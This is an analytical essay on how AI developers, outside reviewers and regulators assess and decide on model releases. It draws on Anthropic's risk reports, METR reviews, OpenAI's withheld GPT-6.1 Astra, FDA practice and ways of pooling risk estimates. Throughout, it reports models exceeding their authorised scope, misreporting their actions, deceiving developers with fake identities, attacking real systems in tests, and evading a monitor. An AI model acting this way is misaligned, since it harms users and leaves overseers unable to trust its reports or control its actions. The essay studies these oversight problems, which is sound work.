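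| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models acting in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| AI automating research | Very low | Low |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapon | Very low but not negligible; revised in August to low | Low |

The revision in the last row followed the discovery of a filter failure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons had not worked on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Outside contractors use these platforms to rate and improve the models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging that would have revealed the failure.

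Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but that the company had probably missed other problems of the same kind.

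The February report described the filters in some detail but did not cover the feedback platforms at all. METR was unlikely to catch the omission because its spring reviews covered sabotage and research automation. A worst-case team might have caught it. Someone told to obtain unfiltered help with a weapon would have had good reason to look for people who already had unfiltered access, whereas someone asked whether the report's argument was sound would naturally have concentrated on the filters it described. Anthropic now says that a dangerous person could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of its contractors.

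Anthropic raised the misalignment rating for a different reason. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, in which models had attacked or entered real systems during tests. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain.

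That can be a sensible way to reason. Suppose a developer's argument implies a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,700, nearly six times what the argument implies, and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. An incident the developer didn't expect should raise that 5%, even if it doesn't refute any particular step in the argument.

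The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought even "low" was generous and leaned towards "medium". One objection to "very low" is that the total risk can't be lower than any of its parts. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as someone corrupting the training data on purpose, as low. If this risk counts towards the total, the total can't be "very low". Anthropic could reply that the rating covers only accidental misalignment, but an executive deciding on a release needs to know about both kinds.

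Mowshowitz also doubted Anthropic's claim that it would notice a model causing trouble, because for months it had not noticed that models in many cybersecurity tests could reach the internet. Assuming the report contained the best arguments Anthropic could find, Mowshowitz came away slightly less confident that the risk was low. By the same reasoning, a reader should worry less when a worst-case report ends with only mild findings. Mowshowitz still welcomed the report, because Anthropic had disclosed many embarrassing failures that it could have kept quiet about.

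As Mowshowitz notes, "low" and "medium" have no strict definition, so neither side can settle which is right. If Anthropic gave even a rough range of probabilities, readers could tell how much the risk had changed between February and August.

### A review written by Claude

The August report also contains a review by the kind of model it assesses. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. Claude finished in 24 minutes. Its review opened by disclosing its conflict of interest ("I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models") and called the misalignment section candid and largely faithful.

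Claude then made three criticisms. One part of the report was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into training. And Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that Claude considered among the most informative about how well aligned its models were, when it could have published a less detailed version. Claude also disclosed that the decision to raise the misalignment rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

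Anthropic called the criticisms fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it published the report without doing so. It has not made the redacted incident public.

Claude's praise should count for very little, because a Mythos 5 that had dangerous goals and could hide them would have every reason to call the report faithful, and a well-behaved model might say the same. Its criticisms are more useful, because Anthropic's staff can check them against the records and because they run against the interest that Claude declared. A model can also read far more internal correspondence in 24 minutes than a human reviewer could in a week. Reporting the argument among senior staff was particularly helpful, because a single word such as "low" doesn't show whether they all agreed on it.

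### Who can order an outside review

A company that chooses its own reviewers can also choose to have none. Anthropic has partly addressed this by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board, request an outside review of a risk report. The Trust had not requested one for the August report, and Mowshowitz thought it should at least do so for the next.

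METR reviewed two sections of the August report anyway, on different terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. The veto was still a problem, because readers can't know whether a company has suppressed a review. There is no sign that Anthropic suppressed any, but a company can rule out that suspicion only by giving up the veto in advance.

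In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a team from METR internal access. Akinai (2026), a Japanese news report, says that six METR staff now have company computers, a place to work, and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can still redact some non-public information. The company explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions.

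METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, resulted from this kind of high-access work. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automation. Anthropic had said in August that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

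In May, METR accepted the rating but not the evidence for it. In November it again accepted the rating, but this time its doubt had practical consequences. Anthropic's policy lists safeguards it plans to complete by the time its models reach the threshold, including much stronger security and comprehensive logs of its AI development. In August, Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic was not close to finishing them. If METR's suspicion is correct, the safeguards were already overdue in July, even though the models were not yet very dangerous.

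In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the writer SE Gyges (2026) argued that it was not, because METR was too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it granted. Gyges was writing after Anthropic had promised to embed METR but before it announced the details. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought that an auditor with such ties would have to withdraw.

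Anthropic's rules on reviewers' financial and personal ties address part of this. But Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government examiner. Gyges is therefore right that METR can't force the company to do anything. METR can still be useful, because a reviewer with no authority can find mistakes and report them publicly, which may be most of what the people making a release decision need.

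### What the reviews changed

The reviews changed what Anthropic wrote. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct the pilot's account of how it had trained Opus 4, and after the May review METR expected Anthropic to revise the February report. The evidence on research automation also improved. METR had recommended looking beyond surveys, and the August report included a test of how often a model could diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release, scored 62.8%, while Anthropic thought a full replacement for its researchers would score 85%. Anthropic might have built this test without METR's advice, since its older tests no longer registered improvement.

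Changes in the ratings are harder to trace to a review. Anthropic attributed the rise in the misalignment rating to incidents and revised the February weapons rating because of the broken filters. METR's criticism may have contributed to the higher rating for research automation, but the models had also become much more capable since February.

The reviews had a limited effect on safeguards. After METR questioned the pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning, Anthropic changed its training to protect that reasoning in later models. But the August report disclosed that the scoring process had still accidentally seen the reasoning in some training episodes, including 5.1% of them for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. More than once, Anthropic had believed it had removed almost every source of the problem and then found others.

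A METR staff member tried to defeat the system that monitors Claude's work inside Anthropic, which is the closest example in the record to the work of a worst-case team. The tester found several new weaknesses. Anthropic said that all of them were less severe than those it already knew about, but this is only mildly comforting because the known weaknesses were worse.

Preparing for a review helped too. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for unauthorised access to real systems and reported three incidents in July. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which included the January incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Anthropic found this fourth incident before METR had written anything, because it had to hand over the complete record. That is a good reason to require a complete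 record even if the reviewer will read only part of it.

Most of the urgent changes, however, followed the incidents themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists changes that the company made in August, when its plans for an independent METR review of the incidents were still at an early stage. Anthropic was right to fix known faults without waiting for METR, but the improvements in safeguards therefore can't be credited mainly to the reviews.

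There is no public evidence that any of these reviews changed a release. Anthropic released Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 before METR finished reviewing them. METR's November review described models as they were almost four months earlier, and at the rate METR reported that month, AI time horizons would have roughly doubled in between. Anthropic has not linked its decision to keep Model 2 internal to any reviewer's advice. In a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress asked whether the company would hold back training runs or deployments until METR had finished its review of the incidents. Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and in its report on them again attributed its rating to the uncertainty the incidents had created.

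The six METR staff could change this, because they already work inside the company and can read the evidence while a model is still in development. They would need to give their view before the launch, and Anthropic would need to publish their advice. Otherwise outsiders couldn't tell whether a timely review had improved the decision or made no difference.

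## Who receives the assessments and who decides

An assessment can affect a release only if it reaches someone with the power to act on it in time. Anthropic's reviewers often finished too late. Other developers route their assessments differently, and some have published very little about who reads them.

### OpenAI's chain of approval

OpenAI set out its procedure in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which it began to rewrite in August 2026. Before a release, staff compile a Capabilities Report with the results of automated tests and anything that should affect how readers interpret them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can either decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or a laboratory study.

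If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also receives a Safeguards Report. In it, staff list the ways the model could cause severe harm, match each one to a safeguard, present evidence that the safeguards work, and assess the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and suggest what would make them adequate. It can also choose to ask independent experts for an opinion.

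At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. That person can reject the group's recommendation or decide without one, because OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse the decision.

The same leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and appoints its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. A group that split four to three over Brindle could therefore send up the same recommendation as a unanimous one. OpenAI requires the group to explain its reasoning, but the framework doesn't mention minority views. An executive would learn a lot from hearing that three of seven specialists had opposed the release.

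OpenAI also tells the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible when choosing between two safeguards that work equally well. When nobody knows how well they work, the instruction could bias the group slightly towards release, and the framework assigns nobody to argue for more caution.

In one respect, though, OpenAI makes uncertainty count against the model. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It added safeguards at once, but concluded that Astra had reached the threshold only on September 1, after more tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to explain how the company complies with new laws, describes this as something it had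 done before, "out of an abundance of caution". Under such a rule, a worst-case team only has to show that the tests can't exclude a dangerous capability. That is much easier than proving the model has one, and it suits a team looking for problems. But the rule governs when OpenAI adds safeguards, not whether they are good enough for a release.

It also matters who writes the reports. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, a month earlier. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. The team's name matters less than whether its members answer to a manager who is also responsible for releasing the product.

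Critics doubt that the board is much of a check. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page hostile to the company, notes that nine of the 11 directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business, also sit on the board of the business. The exceptions are Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, and the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Kolter chairs the board's safety committee, so the overlap is less damaging for release decisions than it first appears. Time is a more practical limit. A committee that receives a summary the night before a launch can in theory reverse the decision, but it would have to be very sure of itself.

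### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar structure but is less specific about who decides. The company tests models for signs that they are approaching capability thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels". If a model reaches one, the developers write a safety case, and Google makes the model generally available only after an internal governance body finds the case adequate. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to some large-scale uses inside Google.

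The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework says the response to a warning might be approved by bodies such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, "and/or" Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Because of the "and/or", an outsider can't tell which council would rule on a particular model or what would happen if two disagreed. This helps explain why the outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming safety case couldn't establish whether anyone had used it to make a release decision.

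xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published still less about its procedure. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, it planned to assign "risk owners" to particular dangers but described no committee comparable to OpenAI's. It relied more on numbers. For example, it would release a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to lie.

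A numerical rule leaves less room for slanted argument, because anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. But all the judgement then goes into choosing the number. A model that lied in 49% of MASK's test cases would pass. MASK is designed to provoke lies, so this wouldn't mean the model lied to half its customers, but it is hard to see why the result should reassure anyone. A worst-case team would be most useful before the company set the number, when the team could still ask what a model that barely passed might do.

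### The model OpenAI withheld

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case of a company's own tests stopping a release. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

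*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) identifies two evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor: staying within its authorised scope and reporting the actions it had taken. A model that oversteps more often and reports it less often does extra damage, because people use its reports to catch the oversteps. Without its monitor, Brindle misuses a password about 3,000 times in a million tasks. If it mentions the misuse in its summary 90% of the time, customers won't hear about 300 of these cases, and if it mentions it only half the time, they won't hear about 1,500.

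OpenAI cancelled the launch of its latest model a day before its developer conference. The Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns voiced by the company's researchers. As far as the public accounts show, nobody had been appointed to argue against the release. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The researchers had test results, and acting on them could lose OpenAI money and embarrass it. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

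Bad news deserves more weight when it comes from people with a reason to prefer good news than when it comes from a team like Brindle's, which also raised alarms about most sound models. A company that wants to sell a model will seldom cancel a sound one by mistake. Cancelling a model as a publicity stunt, which Jackson anticipated some people would suspect, would have been expensive because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

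News reports disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed the model or scrapped it, and both descriptions are partly right. The company dropped that version but said it would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failings.

### What outsiders learned

OpenAI disclosed that the model had fallen short and roughly how, but not enough for outsiders to judge the decision. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez welcomed the decision but noted that the company had not publicly explained what its two criteria meant. He also wanted a way to find out how OpenAI makes such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's in London, thought the flaws posed a real risk to public safety, but said the published information didn't show how likely this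 model was to cause harm.

It is also unclear how the decision fits the company's own framework. The 2025 version tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It covers deception and overstepping only indirectly. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for some uses of highly capable models, and one way to meet that requirement is to show that a model has given minimal signs of deception. If the company planned to rely on that claim for GPT-6.1 Astra, the poor test results would have undermined its Safeguards Report. Alternatively, executives may have decided that the model wasn't good enough to sell. The first explanation would mean that the written procedure worked, while the second would mean that the outcome depended on the good judgement of people who might decide differently next time.

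The comparison with GPT-6 Astra raises another problem. OpenAI had said that model respected security boundaries and stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But on the day OpenAI withheld the successor, UK AISI published tests in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. In these simulations, according to Jackson, it invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to realise it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

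Both sets of results could be accurate, because the institute and the company tested different situations. But if GPT-6 Astra was the standard, that standard may have been too low. Comparing a model with its predecessor helps because any flaw in the tests that affects both models equally will largely cancel out. However, as Wallace and colleagues warned about open-weight models, such comparisons can't replace a fixed standard, and outsiders need to know what that standard is.

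### Clearing the next version

By mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which shows that someone with authority was satisfied. A reader who wants to know whether the problem is gone needs evidence that its cause was fixed because, as Barez put it, training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the cause.

Suppose Brindle fails a test of whether it stays within its permissions. The developer retrains it, with a 50% chance of curing the problem, and it then passes the same test. A cured model would pass 90% of the time, but an uncured one would pass 80% of the time because the developer used the test during retraining. The pass therefore raises the chance that Brindle is cured only from 50% to about 53%. If Brindle instead passed a new test, written by other people, that an uncured model would pass only 20% of the time, the chance would be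 about 82%.

OpenAI seems aware of this issue. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its public account of the earlier model's tests, the company added an explanation of which alignment tests it had built after training. It also warned that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". For a model that follows a cancelled version, the people deciding should see the old scores, the new scores and results from tests that nobody used in retraining. It would also help to show them the cancelled version's results on the new tests, because if that version passes too, the new tests can't detect the fault that led to its cancellation.

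### The assessors inside OpenAI

Until recently, outsiders had no regular way to examine tests like these at OpenAI. The company had supported some independent testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but as a supplement to its own. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, after Anthropic made a similar promise. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

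Transluce's assignment is the most relevant to GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing internal alignment evaluations, including how well they detect deception. The September decision will look better founded if those evaluations are good, but if they are poor, OpenAI may have withheld a sound model or, more worryingly, released others that should have failed. Because Transluce's task is to judge the tests' scope and quality and report its findings, it is a neutral reviewer rather than a worst-case team.

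The pilot gives outsiders less access than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approved of the four choices and was glad that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but thought the pilot fell short of the pledge. An assessor with a narrow assignment can check what OpenAI points to, while someone with an employee's access might find a problem that nobody had thought to include, like the contractor platforms missing from Anthropic's February report.

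The assessors can publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. In its published principles for assessors, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before the findings come out, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

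A short delay before publishing a finding is reasonable when the finding would help attackers, and security researchers routinely accept one. How much the delay matters depends on how fast the company releases models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks apart. A six-week assessment followed by a month's delay would take about ten weeks, so the public might read about one model just as the next went on sale. The delay matters less to OpenAI's executives, who can read the findings immediately.

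Redactions are harder for readers to allow for, because if a report contains no serious finding, the assessors may have found none or OpenAI may have removed one as confidential. The assessors can resolve most of this doubt by stating whether OpenAI removed anything and whether their conclusions would look different with it restored, as METR did in its November review of Anthropic. OpenAI's past conduct is mildly reassuring. It had METR remove a reference to an unpublished draft from METR's write-up of the gpt-oss tests, but METR's conclusions stayed the same.

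None of the four assessors has a vote on releases. Under the framework, their work can reach the Safety Advisory Group as expert opinion, and the chief executive can then accept or reject it.

### Employees who disagree

The most direct source of dissent is the company's own staff. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that some AI company employees think certain unreleased models are unsafe. This dissent is authentic because nobody assigned them to object, and it deserves more weight if they have seen test results that outsiders haven't.

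It is difficult to say how much more, because a large company will have some worried employees whatever it builds. Suppose Brindle's developer has 1,000 employees, and about 10 would think a sound model unsafe, while about 50 would think a seriously flawed one unsafe. "Some employees are worried" would then be true of almost every model, sound or flawed, so its likelihood ratio would be close to 1. Learning that about 50 employees were worried, rather than about 10, would be strong evidence of a serious flaw. So would learning that the worried employees had run the tests.

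A company can collect this information much more easily than a journalist. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and it has a policy for raising concerns, but both depend on an employee taking the first step. The company could instead collect private risk estimates from everyone who worked on the tests, not just from the people deciding.

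### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now affect what large developers must report. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law.

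| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Duties began in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 for the start of enforcement | In force | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Developer's report | A detailed report to the EU's AI Office before a model goes on the market | A public report when a model is released, with a summary of catastrophic risks | Largely as in California |
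| Outside evaluation | Expected, with exceptions | The developer must disclose how far outsiders were involved | Largely as in California |
| Internal disagreement | No general duty to disclose it | No general duty to disclose it, but some protection for employees who report dangers | No general duty to disclose it |

The European code requires the most. A developer that signs it must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold, how it reached its decision, and whether outsiders contributed. It must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The AI Office receives the evaluators' reports along with the developer's own, so it can compare them, but the public may see only a summary.

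The requirement to list conditions that would undermine the argument is particularly useful because it makes a developer name some of its own defeaters in advance. Brindle's developer might write that its case fails if the monitor misses more than 300 acts of misuse in a day. If the monitor later missed 500, the developer couldn't easily explain the number away. OpenAI has adopted this requirement in its Frontier Governance Framework and has committed to consider every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. However, it says only that it "may" obtain outside advice, which is weaker than the code's general expectation.

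SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Customers and journalists can then ask about it, but the disclosure doesn't give anyone a second assessment. The law also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This could matter for a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which the public will never use but the company's own staff might.

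California's protection for employees comes closest to a rule about dissent. Developers may not punish staff responsible for assessing or managing critical risks for reporting a serious danger to the authorities, and the largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. These provisions cover grave dangers and broken rules, but not the more common case in which specialists disagree about the size of a risk. If three of seven specialists thought the remaining risk was 5% and the other four thought it was 1%, none of these laws would require the developer to tell anyone about the split.

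### Two briefings for one committee

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with the same problem for decades. When a company wants to sell a new drug, it gives the agency its trial data, often down to individual patients, and the agency's own scientists reanalyse them. For some difficult cases the agency also convenes an advisory committee of outside specialists. The company writes a briefing document making its case, the agency's reviewers write another based on the same data, and the FDA normally posts both before the meeting. At the meeting both sides present, members of the public can speak, and the committee questions everyone and usually votes. The FDA then decides, and it doesn't have to follow the vote.

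The committee therefore knows which document comes from the company, which has a product to sell, and that the agency's reviewers could check the company's numbers. This is considerably better than having two advocates, because the reviewers are free to agree with the company. Their review is closer to a neutral estimate than to a worst-case report.

The committees' votes seem to influence the FDA's decisions. Daval and colleagues studied decisions from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency approved 97% of the products its committees supported and declined to approve 67% of those they opposed. This doesn't prove that the votes caused the decisions, since the committees and the agency were looking at the same evidence. The committees also don't have a veto, since the agency approved about a third of the products they opposed.

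One of those cases was aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. One of its two main trials appeared to show a benefit and the other didn't. The FDA and Biogen took the unusual step of producing a combined briefing document for the committee meeting in November 2020. The agency's clinical reviewers favoured the drug, but one of its statisticians strongly disagreed in a separate review attached to the document. Ten committee members voted against accepting the positive trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, one was uncertain and nobody voted in favour.

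The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, but on different grounds. The drug reduced a protein in the brain, and the agency thought this was reasonably likely to help patients. Three committee members resigned. A congressional investigation later criticised how closely the agency had worked with Biogen, including on the joint document. Combining the documents had made it harder to tell the regulator's judgement from the company's. The statistician's separate review let the committee see that the agency's own experts were divided, and gave members an independent check on the favourable analysis. This is a single, unusually controversial case, and the joint document didn't mislead the committee.

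American law also requires the FDA, when it approves a new drug, to publish a summary of its review that notes important disagreements, both with the company and within the review team, and explains how it resolved them. The AI rules have no such requirement, but an AI company could adopt the practice voluntarily. For Brindle, it might publish a page recording that two of its seven reviewers opposed the release because nobody can reverse a leak of hospital records, and that the chief executive responded by excluding hospitals.

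The rest of the FDA's system would be harder to copy. A standard FDA review takes most of a year, whereas OpenAI planned to replace GPT-6 Astra after about a month. Drug trials also measure, at least in principle, the outcome that matters, while many tests of AI models measure warning signs of a harm that has never happened. A company could still run a smaller version by giving its developers and a group of outside reviewers the same test logs, having each group write a short briefing, and giving both briefings to a few specialists who work for neither. Companies that have let assessors in already have most of what this requires.

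### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

A dispute arose in November 2026 over whether governments should require such a process. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation that would make developers assess risks, submit to outside testing and host evaluators inside their companies. Governments could block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

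David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic already publishes risk reports and hosts METR's staff, so a law requiring both would require little extra from it, while a smaller rival might have to start from nothing. Barez, who favours independent oversight, raised a similar worry that companies could use outside evaluators to capture regulation.

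The charge fits other parts of the plan less well. A compulsory wait would most affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and a government with the power to block training could use it against Anthropic too. Amodei's interest in the outcome is a reason to look for hidden advantages in details such as who would choose and pay the evaluators and whether small developers would be exempt. It isn't evidence that outside testing is a bad idea. SB 53 already deals with part of the problem by applying its strictest requirements only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

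The wait of 60 to 90 days may be the most important part of the plan for release decisions. Amodei proposed it to slow the use of AI in building more powerful AI, not to improve reviews, but it would allow time for a six-week assessment, a reply from the developer and a meeting where the assessors and the developer answer questions. Under the schedules companies kept in 2026, outside reviewers often had too little time to finish before the next model arrived.

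## Discounting, averaging or keeping assessments separate

Even when every assessment arrives in time, someone has to turn them into a decision. Suppose each of the three documents about Brindle ends with a figure for the chance of a serious flaw: 10% from the neutral estimators, 60% from the worst-case team and 1% in the developer's safety case. The executives value releasing a sound model at +1, releasing a flawed one at −7 and withholding at 0. If the chance of a flaw is *p*, releasing Brindle is worth (1 − *p*) − 7*p*, or 1 − 8*p*, so releasing it is better than withholding it only if *p* is below 12.5%.

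### Averaging the numbers

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that about 800 people at a country fair had guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess (the one in the middle) was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Dietrich and List (2026) use this example in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* to show how combining many judgements can be more accurate than relying on one. When people guess honestly and make different mistakes, the mistakes partly cancel. Using a formula to combine assessments also makes it harder for executives to dismiss a report they dislike.

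The answer depends on the formula, though. A plain average of the three figures is about 24%, which would lead the executives to withhold Brindle. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead, by multiplying the three odds together and taking the cube root, gives about 11%, which would lead them to release it.

Dietrich and List (2014) argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that plain averaging can fairly represent a group's opinions but is hard to justify as a way of finding the truth. One problem is that the result can depend on whether new evidence arrives before or after the averaging. Suppose everyone learns of a test result that is 2.5 times as likely from a sound model as from a flawed one. If the executives average first and then adjust for the test, they get an 11% chance that Brindle is flawed and release it. If each assessor adjusts first and the executives then average, they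 get 14% and withhold it. Someone who controlled when the evidence arrived could therefore control the decision. Averaging log-odds gives about 4.5% in either order.

Averaging log-odds makes most sense when everyone has seen the same evidence. If the assessors have separate evidence, Dietrich and List favour multiplying their assessments. In their example, several climate experts with different evidence each move from a much lower starting point to 90%, so together they should be more than 90% sure. For Brindle, if everyone started at 10%, the team's evidence multiplied the odds by 13.5 and the developer's divided them by 11. Combining the two gives 12%, just low enough for release.

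Now suppose the team changes its 60% to 90% without learning anything new:

| Method | Team writes 60% | Team writes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 24%, withhold | 34%, withhold |
| Average of log-odds | 11%, release | 18%, withhold |
| Multiplying, from a shared 10% | 12%, release | 45%, withhold |
| Median | 10%, release | 10%, release |

The team can stop the release by reporting any figure above 26.5% if the executives use a plain average, or above about 72% if they average log-odds. The developer can also change the outcome without either side running another test. If it answers the team's 90% by cutting its own figure from 1% to 0.1%, the combined estimate under log-odds averaging falls from 23% to 9%, and the executives should release Brindle after all.

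The median resists this kind of exaggeration. As long as the team's figure is above 10% and the developer's is below it, the median is the neutral estimate. But the executives then learn nothing from the other two documents, even if the team has found something terrible. The company can also shift the median by choosing whom to ask. If it commissioned two extra reassuring reports, at 2% and 3%, the median of all five would be 3%.

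Taking medians can also give inconsistent results when assessors estimate several connected quantities. Suppose three assessors estimate how often Brindle misuses passwords in a million tasks and what share of those cases the monitor misses. One says 1,000 and 3%, another 3,000 and 10%, and the last 10,000 and 5%. Their totals for missed misuse are 30, 300 and 500, with a median of 300. But multiplying the median number of misuses by the median share missed gives 3,000 × 5%, or 150. Dietrich and List prove that no rule for combining answers to connected questions like these can always give consistent results, resist manipulation, treat assessors equally and favour neither side of a split.

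In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that no method suits every purpose. One alternative they discuss is to keep the disagreement as a range, here 1% to 60%. The range shows disagreement that a single figure would hide, but it includes 12.5%, so it doesn't settle whether to release Brindle. The worst-case team can also widen the range just by writing 90%.

All these methods combine people's opinions, but the worst-case team's 60% may not be anyone's opinion, since the team had to argue for danger whatever its members believed. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), which develops ways of combining forecasts that work under a wide range of conditions, lists strategic and biased experts among its open questions.

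### Discounting for a known slant

Executives who know about the team's instructions could discount its figure before averaging it. Suppose they divide the team's odds by six. Its 60% becomes 20%, the plain average falls to about 10%, and they release Brindle. But if the team knows about the discount, it can report 90%, which the discount turns back into 60%. The average returns to 24%, and the executives withhold Brindle. If they then divided the odds by 36, the team could report 98% for about the same result.

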